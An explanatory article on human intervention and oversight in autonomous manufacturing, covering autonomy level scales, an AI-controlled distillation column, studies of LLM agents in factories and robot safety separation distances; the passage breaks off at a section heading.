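# Human intervention and oversight in autonomous manufacturing

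## What autonomy means in a factory

Autonomous manufacturing is production by machines and software that choose their own actions, including in situations nobody programmed them for. Human oversight is the work of monitoring these systems, approving what they propose, stepping in when something goes wrong and answering for the result. Factories have had machines that run unattended for generations, but people have mostly made the decisions and answered for the results. Engineers call production fully autonomous when it meets its goals without human help, even when something unforeseen happens. Full autonomy is a stricter condition than lights-out manufacturing, which only means that no people are present on the factory floor, since a lights-out line may simply be repeating a program.

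Mo, Monetti and colleagues (2023) divided progress toward full autonomy into five levels in *A maturity model for the autonomy of manufacturing systems*. They also claimed that people remain crucial throughout because of safety, security and bias. Both the levels and the claim depend on what counts as autonomy, which engineers have not settled.

### Automation and autonomy

An automated machine carries out a task by rules fixed in advance, while an autonomous system chooses what to do. The difference shows in situations the rules don't cover. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a paper about AI systems as teammates, gives the example of a factory robot arm with no autonomy, which assembles parts by repeating a fixed sequence of motions without sensing or deciding anything. Such an arm might work for years with nobody near it, but it would make the same motions even if a part arrived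 upside down.

Some engineers would nonetheless call that arm autonomous, and the confusion has its roots in the word's history. *Industrial autonomous systems* (Müller, Müller et al., 2021) traces the word from law and philosophy, where it meant the right of a person or a nation to govern itself, to the automation research of the later twentieth century, where it became a property of machines. In the broad sense used there, autonomy is the absence of human intervention. Critics found this too simple and added requirements, such as adapting to change and making decisions with incomplete information.

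After reviewing about 200 publications, Müller and colleagues proposed a narrower definition of an industrial autonomous system, as a bounded technical system that reaches its set objectives systematically, without outside intervention, in uncertain conditions. The system may create intermediate goals, but it may not change the overriding ones, which somebody else has set. It is bounded in that its designers have to specify for how long, or in which states, it can operate without people.

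They place intelligent automation between the blind arm and the autonomous system. It adapts, but may need an operator or engineer to help it do so. They write that autonomy adds to ordinary automation the intelligence to handle uncertainty and "the confidence to act without the explicit consent of a human operator". This definition is awkward for anyone who wants people to keep a power of consent over autonomous machines. Autonomy in this sense is compatible with human consent only if people can consent to something other than each action, such as the limits within which the machine acts.

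Manufacturing has no agreed vocabulary for autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in production logistics* reports that even its own specialism, the movement of materials through production, has no common definition. Müller and colleagues complain that some suppliers advertise products as autonomous when they are only highly automated.

*Autonomous Systems* (2018) defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to reach a set of goals by its own means while adapting to its surroundings. Automated machines are often part of larger processes in which human operators supply the autonomy. An ordinary factory copes with late deliveries and jammed grippers because the people in it adapt. The technology's autonomy can then be judged by how much of that adapting people could stop doing.

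### An imagined plant and its layers of control

Suppose a plant makes moulded brackets. A robot loads the moulded parts into a curing oven, where heat hardens the material. A learning controller, software with a model fitted to records of earlier batches, adjusts the oven's temperature and curing time as the material and the load vary. A camera then inspects the cured parts, and image-recognition software passes or rejects each one. One operator looks after the line on each shift.

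All numbers for this plant are illustrative. The oven normally cures 60 parts at 180 °C for 40 minutes. The learning controller may choose any temperature between 170 and 190 °C. This band is part of its operating envelope, the range of conditions and settings within which a system may act by itself. A separate trip cuts the heaters at 210 °C, whatever the controller has requested. Engineers call such a trip a safety function, an automatic protection that they keep separate from ordinary control.

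The robot here is plain automation. The learning controller has a little autonomy, within a narrow band. If the resin supplier changes its formula, the controller can try another temperature, but it can't call the supplier. Someone in the plant has to notice that a call is needed.

Engineers usually draw factory control as a pyramid, with the machinery at the bottom and the business at the top. Conventions differ slightly on what belongs at each level, and the time scales below are rough.

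| Layer | In the imagined plant | Time scale | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Physical process | Parts, resin, heaters, robot arm | Continuous | Nothing while it runs, though they load, clean and repair |
| 1. Sensing and direct control | Temperature sensors, programmable logic controller, robot controller | Milliseconds to seconds | The program and its limits, beforehand |
| 2. Supervisory control | Operator's screens, alarms, learning controller | Seconds to hours | Settings, responses to alarms, stops and restarts |
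| 3. Production operations | Job sequence, batch records, inspection results | Hours to days | Which job runs next, which batches to hold or release |
| 4. Business planning | Orders, purchasing, delivery dates | Days to months | What to make, what to buy, what to promise customers |

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machines in real time. In the oven, it compares the measured temperature with the target many times a minute and turns the heaters up or down. People couldn't approve each adjustment and don't need to, because they make their decision one level above the PLC, by choosing the target temperature it has to hold.

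In the imagined plant, the learning controller chooses that target, which an operator in an older plant would choose from experience and a recipe card. The controller takes over this decision at the layer where the operator had the most to do, and leaves the PLC beneath it mostly unchanged. People at levels 3 and 4 may not notice the change. The process engineer who wrote the limits now matters more, because the limits have to hold for temperatures that no person chose.

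Engineers can also move decisions out of the upper layers. *A classification pattern for autonomous control methods in logistics* (Windt, Becker and colleagues, 2010) describes a shift from central planning to decentralised, real-time control, in which individual logistics objects control production and transport. If the imagined plant had several ovens, each tray of brackets could carry a tag, and software could choose the tray's next oven in real time, with no planner fixing the order that morning. The planner would instead choose the rule for assigning trays to ovens and accept the resulting sequence.

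### The five-level model

Mo and colleagues based their scale on the maturity models used in software engineering, which grade how well developed a capability is. Their scale has five Autonomous Levels, AL1 to AL5, and the operator has a different job at each.

At AL1, the factory without autonomy, the machines are not connected and the operator is the only central control, so production depends on that person's decisions and actions. At AL2, the basic automated factory, a central control system links the machines and has some information about their context, but operators still have to intervene in many tasks.

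At AL3, the adaptable factory, systems share data continuously, predict events and adapt some of their own behaviour. Operators receive suggestions for improving the process, and people still control the main tasks, either directly or through the central system. At AL4, the semi-autonomous factory, the system decides its own course of action within set boundaries. Operators work alongside it, and people still monitor the goals and the response to major disturbances. At AL5, the fully autonomous factory, the system adapts to unforeseen events and picks the best option for all the connected equipment without human intervention, and operators have no necessary task under the model.

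The big change for the operator comes between AL3 and AL4. At AL3 a suggestion has no effect until someone accepts it, whereas at AL4 the system acts first and the operator has to notice if it shouldn't have. Jobs like this are much older than machine learning. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation over the previous 15 years had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

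A factory's autonomy level depends on grades for many separate features, which Mo and colleagues sort into six categories: data and knowledge, process, interactions, infrastructure, self-management and measurement. They tried the scheme on one real assembly cell, which came out of the European research project IDEAS (2010–2013) and assembled two variants of an electronic control unit for vehicles. The cell scored 4 out of 5 for its modules' ability to configure themselves, which was what its builders cared about. It scored 1 for reliability, because it had no routine for recovering from a failure, and 1 each for safety, cybersecurity and awareness of context. Somebody still had to unload the workpieces by hand. The results by category ranged from AL1 to AL3, and Mo and colleagues concluded that the cell had not completed the step from AL2 to AL3.

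They reasonably declined to reduce this to one number. A cell that can rearrange itself but can't recover from a fault still needs a person nearby. The imagined plant is just as uneven, with a learning controller that behaves like AL4 within its temperature band and a robot that belongs at AL2. An operator told only that the whole plant is "level 3" would learn almost nothing about what to watch.

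Mo and colleagues admit that some of the model's criteria are matters of judgement, so two evaluators may grade the same plant differently, and that a single worked example provides little validation. They also gave the top grades to technology that manufacturers do not yet use outside some research demonstrators. They wrote that, as of early 2023, even the leading semiconductor, aerospace and automotive industries had not reached the highest level. They added that high autonomy isn't the goal for most manufacturing systems, but did not settle whether it should be.

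The model also contains a tension that they do not discuss. AL5 means production without human intervention, yet the top grade for the feature "interaction with humans" goes to complete collaboration, in which people and machines share compatible goals and coordinate their work. Perhaps people may still take part at AL5, but the system never needs their help to recover from a problem. That reading would fit the paper's remark that a high level of autonomy "should not imply the exclusion of humans".

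Level numbers also do not carry over from one scale to another. At level 4 of the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, the agent always has full autonomy, but a human can override it. In the definition of AL4, people monitor goals and disturbances, and there is no mention of an override. A manager who buys a "level 4" system would have to ask whether the operator can stop it.

### Three reasons and three powers

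In one sentence of background, Mo and colleagues write that human intelligence remains pivotal to autonomous systems because of safety, security and bias issues, and that keeping people informed, enabling their consent and letting them intervene makes the system effective and ethical.

All three reasons apply in the imagined plant. The oven can start a fire and the robot can crush a hand (safety). An intruder on the network could change the oven's target or falsify the reading on the operator's screen (security). If the camera's software learned mostly from dark brackets, it may reject good pale ones far more often than good dark ones (bias). The three powers let the operator see what the controller is doing and why, agree or refuse before it acts, and stop it.

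The sentence doesn't explain why these reasons justify giving people these powers. The fact that an oven is dangerous doesn't show that a person is the best protection against it, and the trip on the heaters will act faster than anyone could. Mo and colleagues also don't say which power is supposed to address which problem. For example, an operator with a working stop button may have no idea that the camera is biased.

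For support, Mo and colleagues cite only a 2008 article by Windt, Böse and Philipp, *Autonomy in production logistics: Identification, characterisation and application*. It belongs to the same line of research as the trays that pick their own oven, and that research aims to define autonomous control and distinguish it from conventional planning. Mo and colleagues also cite the article a page earlier, where it fits, for a definition of autonomy as the capability of individual entities to act and collaborate towards a goal without external influence.

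The article can support an account of what autonomy in logistics is, but it looks like a poor fit for a claim about safety, security, bias and ethics. If anything, the definition weighs against that claim, because an operator who withholds consent is an external influence. The claim that people are pivotal, and that they need these three powers, is better read as Mo and colleagues' own, and it needs other evidence.

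Their paper does support one part of it somewhat better. They cite a study of autonomous ships to show that it is difficult to build a system whose operator can still regain control in exceptional situations. They also cite the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who found that operators become less aware and less prepared to take over as a system grows more reliable. Both points are about intervention and not bias, and the second is as much a warning as a recommendation.

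### Consent, veto and being told afterwards

"Keeping a human involved" can mean several quite different things, and engineers had a scale for separating them long before factories had learning controllers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. They set out ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer, which run in substance as follows:

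1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
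7. The computer does the whole job and necessarily tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does the job, whether to tell the person.

Consent (level 5), veto (level 6) and notice afterwards (level 7) are easy to confuse. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

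Suppose the learning controller decides to raise the oven's temperature from 180 to 186 °C while the operator is across the hall clearing a jam (the temperatures and times here are illustrative). At level 5 the oven stays at 180 °C until the operator comes back and agrees, which engineers call management by consent. At level 6 a message appears, and the oven heats up after five minutes because the operator hasn't objected. At level 7 the oven heats up immediately and the operator finds a note about it afterward, when a batch of brackets may already be ruined. At level 8 the operator gets no note but can check a log if they suspect something.

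Engineers often describe the same differences in terms of a loop. A person who approves each action is in the loop (level 5), a person who supervises and can step in is on the loop (level 6), and a person with no part in the action is out of the loop (level 7). At level 7 the system still informs the person promptly, so a supplier could truthfully promise that operators are "always informed" while giving them no say in the action.

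The three powers Mo and colleagues describe don't correspond exactly to levels on the scale, though. People need information at levels 5 and 6 as well as at level 7, since they can't sensibly approve or veto a change they don't understand. Intervention also includes more than a veto. An operator at level 7 who finds the note in time can still turn the oven down halfway through the cure, but the scale has no separate level for interrupting an action that has already begun.

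### Four functions within one decision

A single number also does not show which part of the work the computer has taken over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, and the model was meant to help them choose which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it.

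The robot in the imagined plant acts fully automatically but makes almost no decisions. The camera system automates all four functions: it takes the picture, classifies the part, decides to reject it and triggers the pusher that knocks it off the belt. Suppose the plant's managers require the operator's approval for every change to the oven's temperature, which puts decision-making at level 5. The sensors still gather the information and the learning controller still analyses it, both without human help. The operator reads on a screen that a rise of 6 °C (illustrative) should reduce rejects.

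The operator formally consents to the proposal, but it rests on readings the operator did not take and a model the operator probably can't inspect. If a sensor has drifted, the proposal will look as reasonable as it would with a good sensor. To refuse it for the right reason, the operator needs another way to check the facts, such as a second thermometer or a look at the last tray of brackets. Specifying level 5 in the plant's procedures guarantees that the operator can approve proposals, but gives little indication of whether the operator has grounds for doing so.

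The four functions don't include choosing goals. *Autonomous Systems* counts choosing among possible goals as one of the five aspects of autonomy, whereas Müller and colleagues let a system choose only intermediate goals. In the imagined plant, the learning controller can't choose between temperatures until it has a figure for how many extra rejects are worth a given saving in energy. A process engineer supplies that figure, and may have entered it only once, when the oven was new.

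## How far factories run without people

Some factories make goods for days or weeks with nobody on the floor, and one chemical company has let a learning controller run part of a plant for most of a year. Neither amounts to full autonomy, because people still deal with unforeseen problems. *A Concept for Autonomous Problem-Solving in Intralogistics Scenarios* (Sigel and Jazdi, 2025) calls fully autonomous industrial systems "largely unrealized". Mo and colleagues graded an assembly cell below level 3 on their five-level scale, but that cell is more than ten years old, and some newer systems do much better.

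### Lights-out plants

The best-known lights-out plants belong to FANUC, a Japanese company that uses its own robots to build more robots. According to a widely repeated account from the early 2000s, its machines could work unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. In China such plants are called "dark factories". Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened one in Beijing in 2024 and says the plant can make ten million phones a year, working around the clock.

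Both figures come from the companies themselves, and neither measures how well the plant handles faults. A production line that stops at the first unfamiliar fault can still run unattended for 30 days if no such fault occurs.

A long unattended run also depends on work that people do before and after it. If the imagined bracket plant runs overnight with nobody there, the operator has to load enough parts and check that the robot has the right program before going home. Every few weeks, a technician has to clean the camera's lens and replace worn gripper pads. If the next order is for a larger bracket, somebody has to fit a different gripper, teach the robot new positions and set new temperature limits for the oven. Someone at home may be watching the alarms on a phone, in which case the plant is still supervised, but remotely. If the robot drops a tray during the night, the line probably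 waits for a person to pick it up.

Set-up accounts for a large part of the human work in automated factories. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers choose, install and wire the hardware, write the program, test it in simulation and tune it on site before a conventional PLC can control anything. The PLC then carries out a mostly fixed task. If the task changes, engineers must repeat the steps affected by the change. A plant that makes one product all year therefore needs much less of this work than one that changes products every week. Both may run unstaffed at night, so the absence of workers may reflect how steady the orders are more than how autonomous the machines are.

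Sigel and Jazdi give an example of an exception. A driverless vehicle carrying goods between a warehouse and a production area meets a pallet in its path. It can't drive around the pallet or move it, so it stops and waits for a worker. Another vehicle in the same fleet may be able to carry pallets. A person walking past would see immediately that this second vehicle could clear the path, but current systems don't work that out unless an engineer has modelled this kind of task in advance.

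### A distillation column under AI control

The best evidence against this sceptical picture comes from a chemical plant in Japan. Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems, announced that AI had controlled a plant belonging to the chemical company JSR for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Although the headline refers to a chemical plant, the AI controlled only a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points.

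The job was hard because the two substances in the column had similar boiling points. The valves also had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within its specification, while using as much waste heat as possible to save energy. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional controllers couldn't manage all of this, so experienced operators had been judging the valve settings and entering them by hand. The AI took over those settings, so it had more direct control than the imagined plant's learning controller, which only chooses a target temperature.

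The AI used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score for the results. Yokogawa and JSR built a simulated plant from the design information and trained the AI there instead of on the real column. They then checked its behaviour against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data from the plant. They also asked veteran operators whether the AI's instructions were satisfactory. The AI controlled the real valves only after these checks. The project took a year and a half.

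The existing protections stayed in place. Interlocks prevented equipment from starting under the wrong conditions, and the control system worked with the emergency shutoff devices and the fire protection system. The companies had also planned for an AI malfunction. People kept watching, and according to Yokogawa "basically, no human intervention was required". "Basically" leaves room for an occasional intervention, and it's unclear from the announcement whether there were any.

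The trial continued after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI had by then controlled the column for almost a year, and that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted it. The AI coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the seasons, and used 40% less steam than manual control had needed to maintain the liquid level. Engineers had modified the plant during the shutdown, and the same AI model still worked afterwards. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because the model had learned from a simulation of the old plant.

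This account comes entirely from the companies themselves, one of which sells the product. Still, a plant operator is unlikely to give AI permanent control of a column if it keeps producing bad batches. If the account is roughly right, AI can take over not only simple, repetitive jobs but also work that depended on years of human experience, and can do that work better than the experienced people did.

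But the trial doesn't show that a plant can handle the unforeseen by itself. Bad weather was a familiar problem at this plant, so engineers could prepare for it. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle new situations "to a certain extent". The AI could adjust valves but not repair them, and people carried out the maintenance shutdown. In the five-level model, this looks like level 4 behaviour in one column, with people still responsible for the boundaries and for major disturbances.

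### Agents built on foundation models

Yokogawa's controller learned one job, but engineers are now experimenting with more general software called foundation-model agents. These agents use a large general-purpose AI model to plan actions, which they carry out through tools such as databases, simulators or machine commands. Because they can read maintenance logs and follow instructions in ordinary language, they could plausibly handle events that nobody programmed for.

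In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed published research on such agents. They screened 2,341 publications and kept 88, each describing a concrete application or case study in which a foundation model took part in decisions and did more than produce text. They then placed each system on the nine-step scale of technology readiness levels, which runs from basic principles to operational use.

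Of the 88 systems, 66 (75.0%) were at levels 4 to 6, which cover laboratory validation and demonstration. Another 14 (15.9%) were at levels 1 to 3. Only 8 (9.1%) offered evidence from levels 7 to 9, where deployment begins. Even that is a generous count of agents doing routine work, because level 7 includes system prototypes.

Only 19 of the 88 publications were about production and manufacturing control. The largest group, with 34, covered areas such as power grids, computer networks and transport. Assisting a user was the most common purpose, making up 30.9% of all the purposes the reviewers counted. Planning made up only 6.5%, compared with 35.6% in an earlier review of conventional software agents in industry. Henkel and colleagues suggest that unreliable output may be one reason for the drop. So the typical industrial agent in this literature helps a person do a job and does not run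 production.

The review has some obvious limitations, which it discusses. Companies may keep working systems secret or have no reason to publish about them, so the 9.1% figure may understate deployment. The review also excluded purely conceptual papers, which makes the field look more mature than it is. Its search was run on 8 September 2025, and missing a year of later work matters in a field so young that nearly all the publications found were from 2024 and 2025.

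The reviewers also counted the limitations that the publications reported. There were 308 mentions in all, and these were the most frequent:

| Limitation | Mentions | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited generalisation | 44 | Tests only in simulation, on a narrow benchmark or at a single site |
| Hallucination and instability | 33 | Invented facts, errors in numbers and logic, different results in repeated runs |
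| Poor or scarce data | 33 | Too little data from the field, reliance on synthetic or biased data |
| Computing cost and delay | 29 | Slow responses, trouble serving many requests at once |
| Sensitivity to prompts | 22 | Changes in behaviour after small changes in wording |
| Integration with existing tools | 20 | Format conversions, inconsistent interfaces, dependence on vendors |
| Faulty use of tools | 17 | Invalid code, plans that machines can't execute |
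| Privacy and security | 16 | Leaked data, hidden instructions that manipulate the agent |

Henkel and colleagues warn that how often a limitation is mentioned doesn't measure how serious it is. A plant manager might care little about computing costs but reject an agent outright because it gives different answers to the same question. They also found that most of the systems had not been shown to keep working, or at least degrade gracefully, when a component failed. Most conventional industrial agents hadn't either.

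### A simulated factory run by agents

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) directly tested agents in charge of production by simulating a small factory modelled on a real demonstration laboratory. The factory has six modules around a hexagonal conveyor belt and makes plates holding up to five wooden blocks. One module supplies the plates, two insert blocks, and the others inspect, recycle and deliver. The agents controlled the modules by calling functions such as "move plate" or "insert".

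The experiment compared three ways of organising the agents. In the first, a central coordinator controlled the belt and gave orders to an agent at each module. In the second, the module agents passed plates and messages to each other without a coordinator. In the third, a single agent controlled everything. All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, which the researchers ran on their own workstation.

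Each design went through nine challenges, with ten runs of each. The first six were increasingly complex orders, and the last three involved faults that the factory did not report. In challenge 8, for example, an assembly module reports that it has placed a block when it has placed nothing. The agents had no instructions for handling such failures and had to notice that the reports didn't match the results.

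| Challenge | Central coordinator | Agents as peers | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5. Single orders, including a refill and a rejected product | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6. Two orders at the same time | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7. One module holds only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8. A module reports placing blocks but places none | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9. A belt segment reports moving a plate but doesn't | 100% | 50% | 40% |
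| Average of all nine | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The averages are misleadingly high because they include so many routine orders. Köhle and colleagues say that conventional software handles fixed production sequences reliably, so the last three cases are the interesting ones. Across those three, the average solve rate is about 63% for the coordinator and 80% for each of the other two designs.

Still, the agents often found a way around faults that no engineer had described to them, which is impressive because a conventional program would need an engineer to anticipate each fault. When one module had only defective blocks, the single agent switched to the other assembly module in all ten runs.

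Each design failed on a different fault. The coordinator was excellent with the broken belt because it had an overview of the routes and few other tasks. With the defective blocks it mostly got stuck, sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection for an average of about 1,050 seconds until time ran out. The single agent handled the defective blocks every time but failed on the belt in six runs out of ten. A manager choosing between these designs would need to know which fault to expect, but the exercise was meant to represent situations where nobody knows that.

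The agents also had help that might not be available in a real factory. Before each step, software gave them the location of every plate and removed any action that was physically impossible. When the researchers took away the information about the plates and other factory conditions, the single agent's success rate with the broken belt fell from 40% to 20%. In a real plant, this information would have to come from sensors, which can be wrong. Köhle and colleagues did not test their agents on physical equipment, and they acknowledge that noisy sensors and slow communication would make the job harder.

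Mistakes in the simulation also did no damage, so an agent that suspected a bad module could retry it a few times to check. With the defective blocks, the single agent needed between 23 and 77 actions, while an agent that knew about the fault could have finished in 18. In the imagined plant, some of those extra actions would ruin brackets.

Even this factory needed a person during one of the routine orders, when a magazine of blocks was empty and the agent had to request a refill and wait for an operator to confirm it. The researchers also propose an alternative in which people would do more. The agents would write a production program and test it in the simulation, and an engineer would review and approve it before it reached any real machine.

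### An agent in the hands of robot engineers

Agents might be able to take over some of the engineering that lights-out production depends on, even if they can't yet run the floor alone. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) tried this at AKE Technologies, a small German company that builds robotic production systems. Four AKE engineers took part, each with at least seven years of experience in the simulation software the company uses.

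The four engineers worked on realistic tasks on two days, eight weeks apart. The six types of task were extending an existing program, documenting one, finding errors, reversing a robot's path, generating movements between a set of positions, and stacking batteries. Each engineer was to do half of the tasks with an agent and half without on the first day, then swap on the second, so that they did every type both ways. One engineer missed the second day. The head of the robot programming team wrote the tasks, set the time limits, and graded the solutions from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the solution met the company's expectations.

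| Result | Day 1, with agent | Day 1, without | Day 2, with agent | Day 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished in time | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Average grade for functionality | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Average grade for code quality | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Average grade for readability | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Breaches of programming standards | 25 | 11 | 16 | 15 |

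Over both days, the engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The solutions with the agent were about as good as those without it only for generating movements between positions, which requires a lot of nearly identical code. One engineer finished this task faster with the agent on the second day than without it on the first.

Part of the problem was how the engineers used the agent. They asked it to make every change, even adding or removing a comma, and it often rewrote large parts of the program. Its first answer was often a good start, but it drifted away from correct solutions as the conversation grew longer. Fares and Herbold think training would help, and the gaps in code quality and readability shrank between the two days. But they also gave the agent the robot language's reference manual for the second day, so it's hard to tell how much of the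 improvement came from practice.

Another problem looks harder to fix with training. The engineers normally check a robot's movements by watching them in a simulator, which the agent couldn't see. A program can be valid and still send the arm through a fence, and one complaint was that the agent saw only the code, not the real conditions in the robot cell.

The trial had only four engineers, too few to support much of a conclusion about robot engineering in general. The head of the team knew which solutions came from the agent, which may have affected his grades. The company also couldn't send its customers' data to an outside service, so the agent had to use an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, on a local server with a single graphics processor. A stronger model might well have done better, but many small manufacturers have the same confidentiality concerns and may not be able to use the best model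 on the market. The trial is decent evidence that an agent doesn't immediately make experienced engineers faster, but weak evidence about what agents could do after a year of practice.

### Why exceptions go to people

A conventional program can only handle what its designers thought of. Training data puts a similar limit on learning systems, which were supposed to escape it. Anomalies are rare and irregular, as Sigel and Jazdi point out, and they vary widely in type. The camera in the imagined plant might have been trained on 50,000 pictures of brackets, of which 40 show a crack and none shows a scrap of glove stuck to the surface. Another year of production would mostly add pictures of ordinary brackets. Engineers can simulate some of the missing cases, as Yokogawa did for the distillation column, but only if someone has thought of the fault, or at least of the physics behind it.

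Foundation models may help with this, because they bring general knowledge from outside the plant. Sigel and Jazdi propose using them to let a fleet of vehicles work out that one vehicle could carry away a pallet blocking another. Their proposal is still an untested concept, but the agents in the simulated factory did something similar when they sent plates around a broken belt. Machines can therefore deal with some new situations, but not dependably.

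A PLC running a fixed program does the same thing every time it meets the same conditions, but a language model may not. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Industrial Agentic AI* that a model's varying outputs can damage equipment or disrupt production if nothing checks them first. Some of the variation is deliberate. Köhle and colleagues chose a setting that made their model's answers somewhat random so that the agents would try different solutions to a problem. This is useful for exploring, but it makes testing much less informative. A fixed program that passes a test should pass it again tomorrow, but when an agent solves a problem in four runs out of ten, the plant's staff can't tell whether the next run will succeed.

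Agents are also much slower than a PLC, which reacts within milliseconds. In the simulated factory, the fastest design took an average of 71 seconds to complete the simplest order, which required 18 actions, or about four seconds per action. That is fast enough to choose another route for a plate but far too slow to stop a robot arm that is about to hit someone, so an agent of this kind has to sit above the PLC and the safety functions and can't replace them.

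Physical mistakes are also hard to undo. A programmer can discard an agent's work and return to the previous version, but a cured bracket cannot be returned to its uncured state. Ren and colleagues point out that later steps in an industrial task depend on the physical results of earlier ones, so a small early error can affect all the steps after it. If the robot in the imagined plant loads a tray slightly crooked, the oven may heat the parts unevenly, and the camera may reject half the batch an hour later.

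Software development is a useful comparison because AI agents have been more successful there than in factories, and their work is easier to check. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about how they use AI to develop software. None reported production use of agents that build complete software from a general request or maintain it by themselves. At most of the companies, the most autonomous AI in regular use was an assistant. Where agents were responsible for particular tasks, a person still had to verify the results. If companies keep human review for code, which they can test before release and correct afterwards, they seem unlikely to drop it sooner for equipment such as ovens.

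Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction between planning an action and carrying it out. They consider it risky to let AI control machines directly in real time, since errors could lead to physical accidents. In their design, the agent writes a control program, and fixed logic then runs the machine. In a small sorting demonstration, the agent received a description of the job, then wrote and installed the program without human help. But three coloured lights stood in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm, so a mistake could only have lit the wrong light. The design removes the variation while the machine is running, but any error in the program will repeat until somebody notices it.

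For now, exceptions go to people partly because people can look beyond the information the system uses to represent the problem. An operator can pick up a bracket and scratch it, or ask the last shift what it changed. Sigel and Jazdi accept that some situations will still need human help, but ask that a system at least recognise when it has reached its limits and request that help. This is a sensible minimum, but harder to achieve than it sounds. The coordinator that kept sending a plate back and forth could move plates and give orders to the other agents, but it had no function for telling a person that it was stuck. Even with such a function, it would first have had to recognise that it was repeating the same moves.

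## Safety and the limits of automatic protection

Safety is the first reason Mo and colleagues give for keeping people involved, but automatic protection can react faster than a person. If someone walks toward the robot in the imagined bracket plant, a laser scanner can stop the arm before the operator has looked up from the screen. A person watching for trouble would be a poor substitute for that scanner.

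But the scanner only protects people if its settings are right. Suppose a technician fits a longer gripper for a new product, extending the arm's reach by 30 cm. The scanner still stops the arm at the old distance, which is now too short. Someone has to realise that changing the gripper affects the scanner's settings.

Protection therefore depends both on machines, which are better at detecting a known danger and stopping in time, and on people, who judge whether the protection still fits the plant. The claim that people are pivotal to safety is plausible for that judgement but wrong for detection and stopping.

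### How far a person must stay from a robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules for robots working near people. The 2011 edition of its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, did not cover people and robots sharing a workspace. ISO covered this in 2016 in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the texts and found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates part of that specification as a requirement.

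One method in the specification, speed and separation monitoring, lets a robot run with people nearby as long as it can stop before anyone reaches it. Engineers calculate a protective separation distance, the smallest gap that still leaves enough time to stop. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

Distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

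The reaction time here is the system's, from detecting the person to starting to brake. The allowances cover how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before it registers, and errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. With illustrative values for the imagined plant, the sum looks like this:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks on until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
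| Robot moves before it begins to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot moves while braking | Measured on the robot | 0.20 m |
| Total before allowances | | 0.94 m |

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses allowances of 8 cm for intrusion and 2 cm for each of the two position errors. Adding these would bring the plant's distance to 1.06 m.

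Suppose the plant removed the scanner and relied on the operator to see the danger and press a stop button, which takes one second longer. In that second the person walks another 1.6 m and the robot moves another 1.0 m. The required distance grows by 2.6 m, to 3.54 m before allowances, and many robot cells don't have that much room. The delay could be longer than a second if the operator is across the hall clearing a jam.

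A robot can sometimes slow down instead of stopping when a person comes near. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the protective field and runs at normal speed when the warning field is clear. When someone is in the warning field but outside the protective field, the robot's speed increases linearly with the person's distance. If the protective field ended at 1.1 m and the warning field at 2.1 m, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 1.6 m away.

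The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation* recalculates the stop zone around each part of the robot's arm every 0.1 seconds, enlarging it as the robot speeds up and shrinking it as the robot slows down. Safety interventions still made production take 11% longer. This delay was smaller than with a conventional method that adjusts speed by distance, but it would still be noticeable in a plant.

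### The judgement behind the numbers

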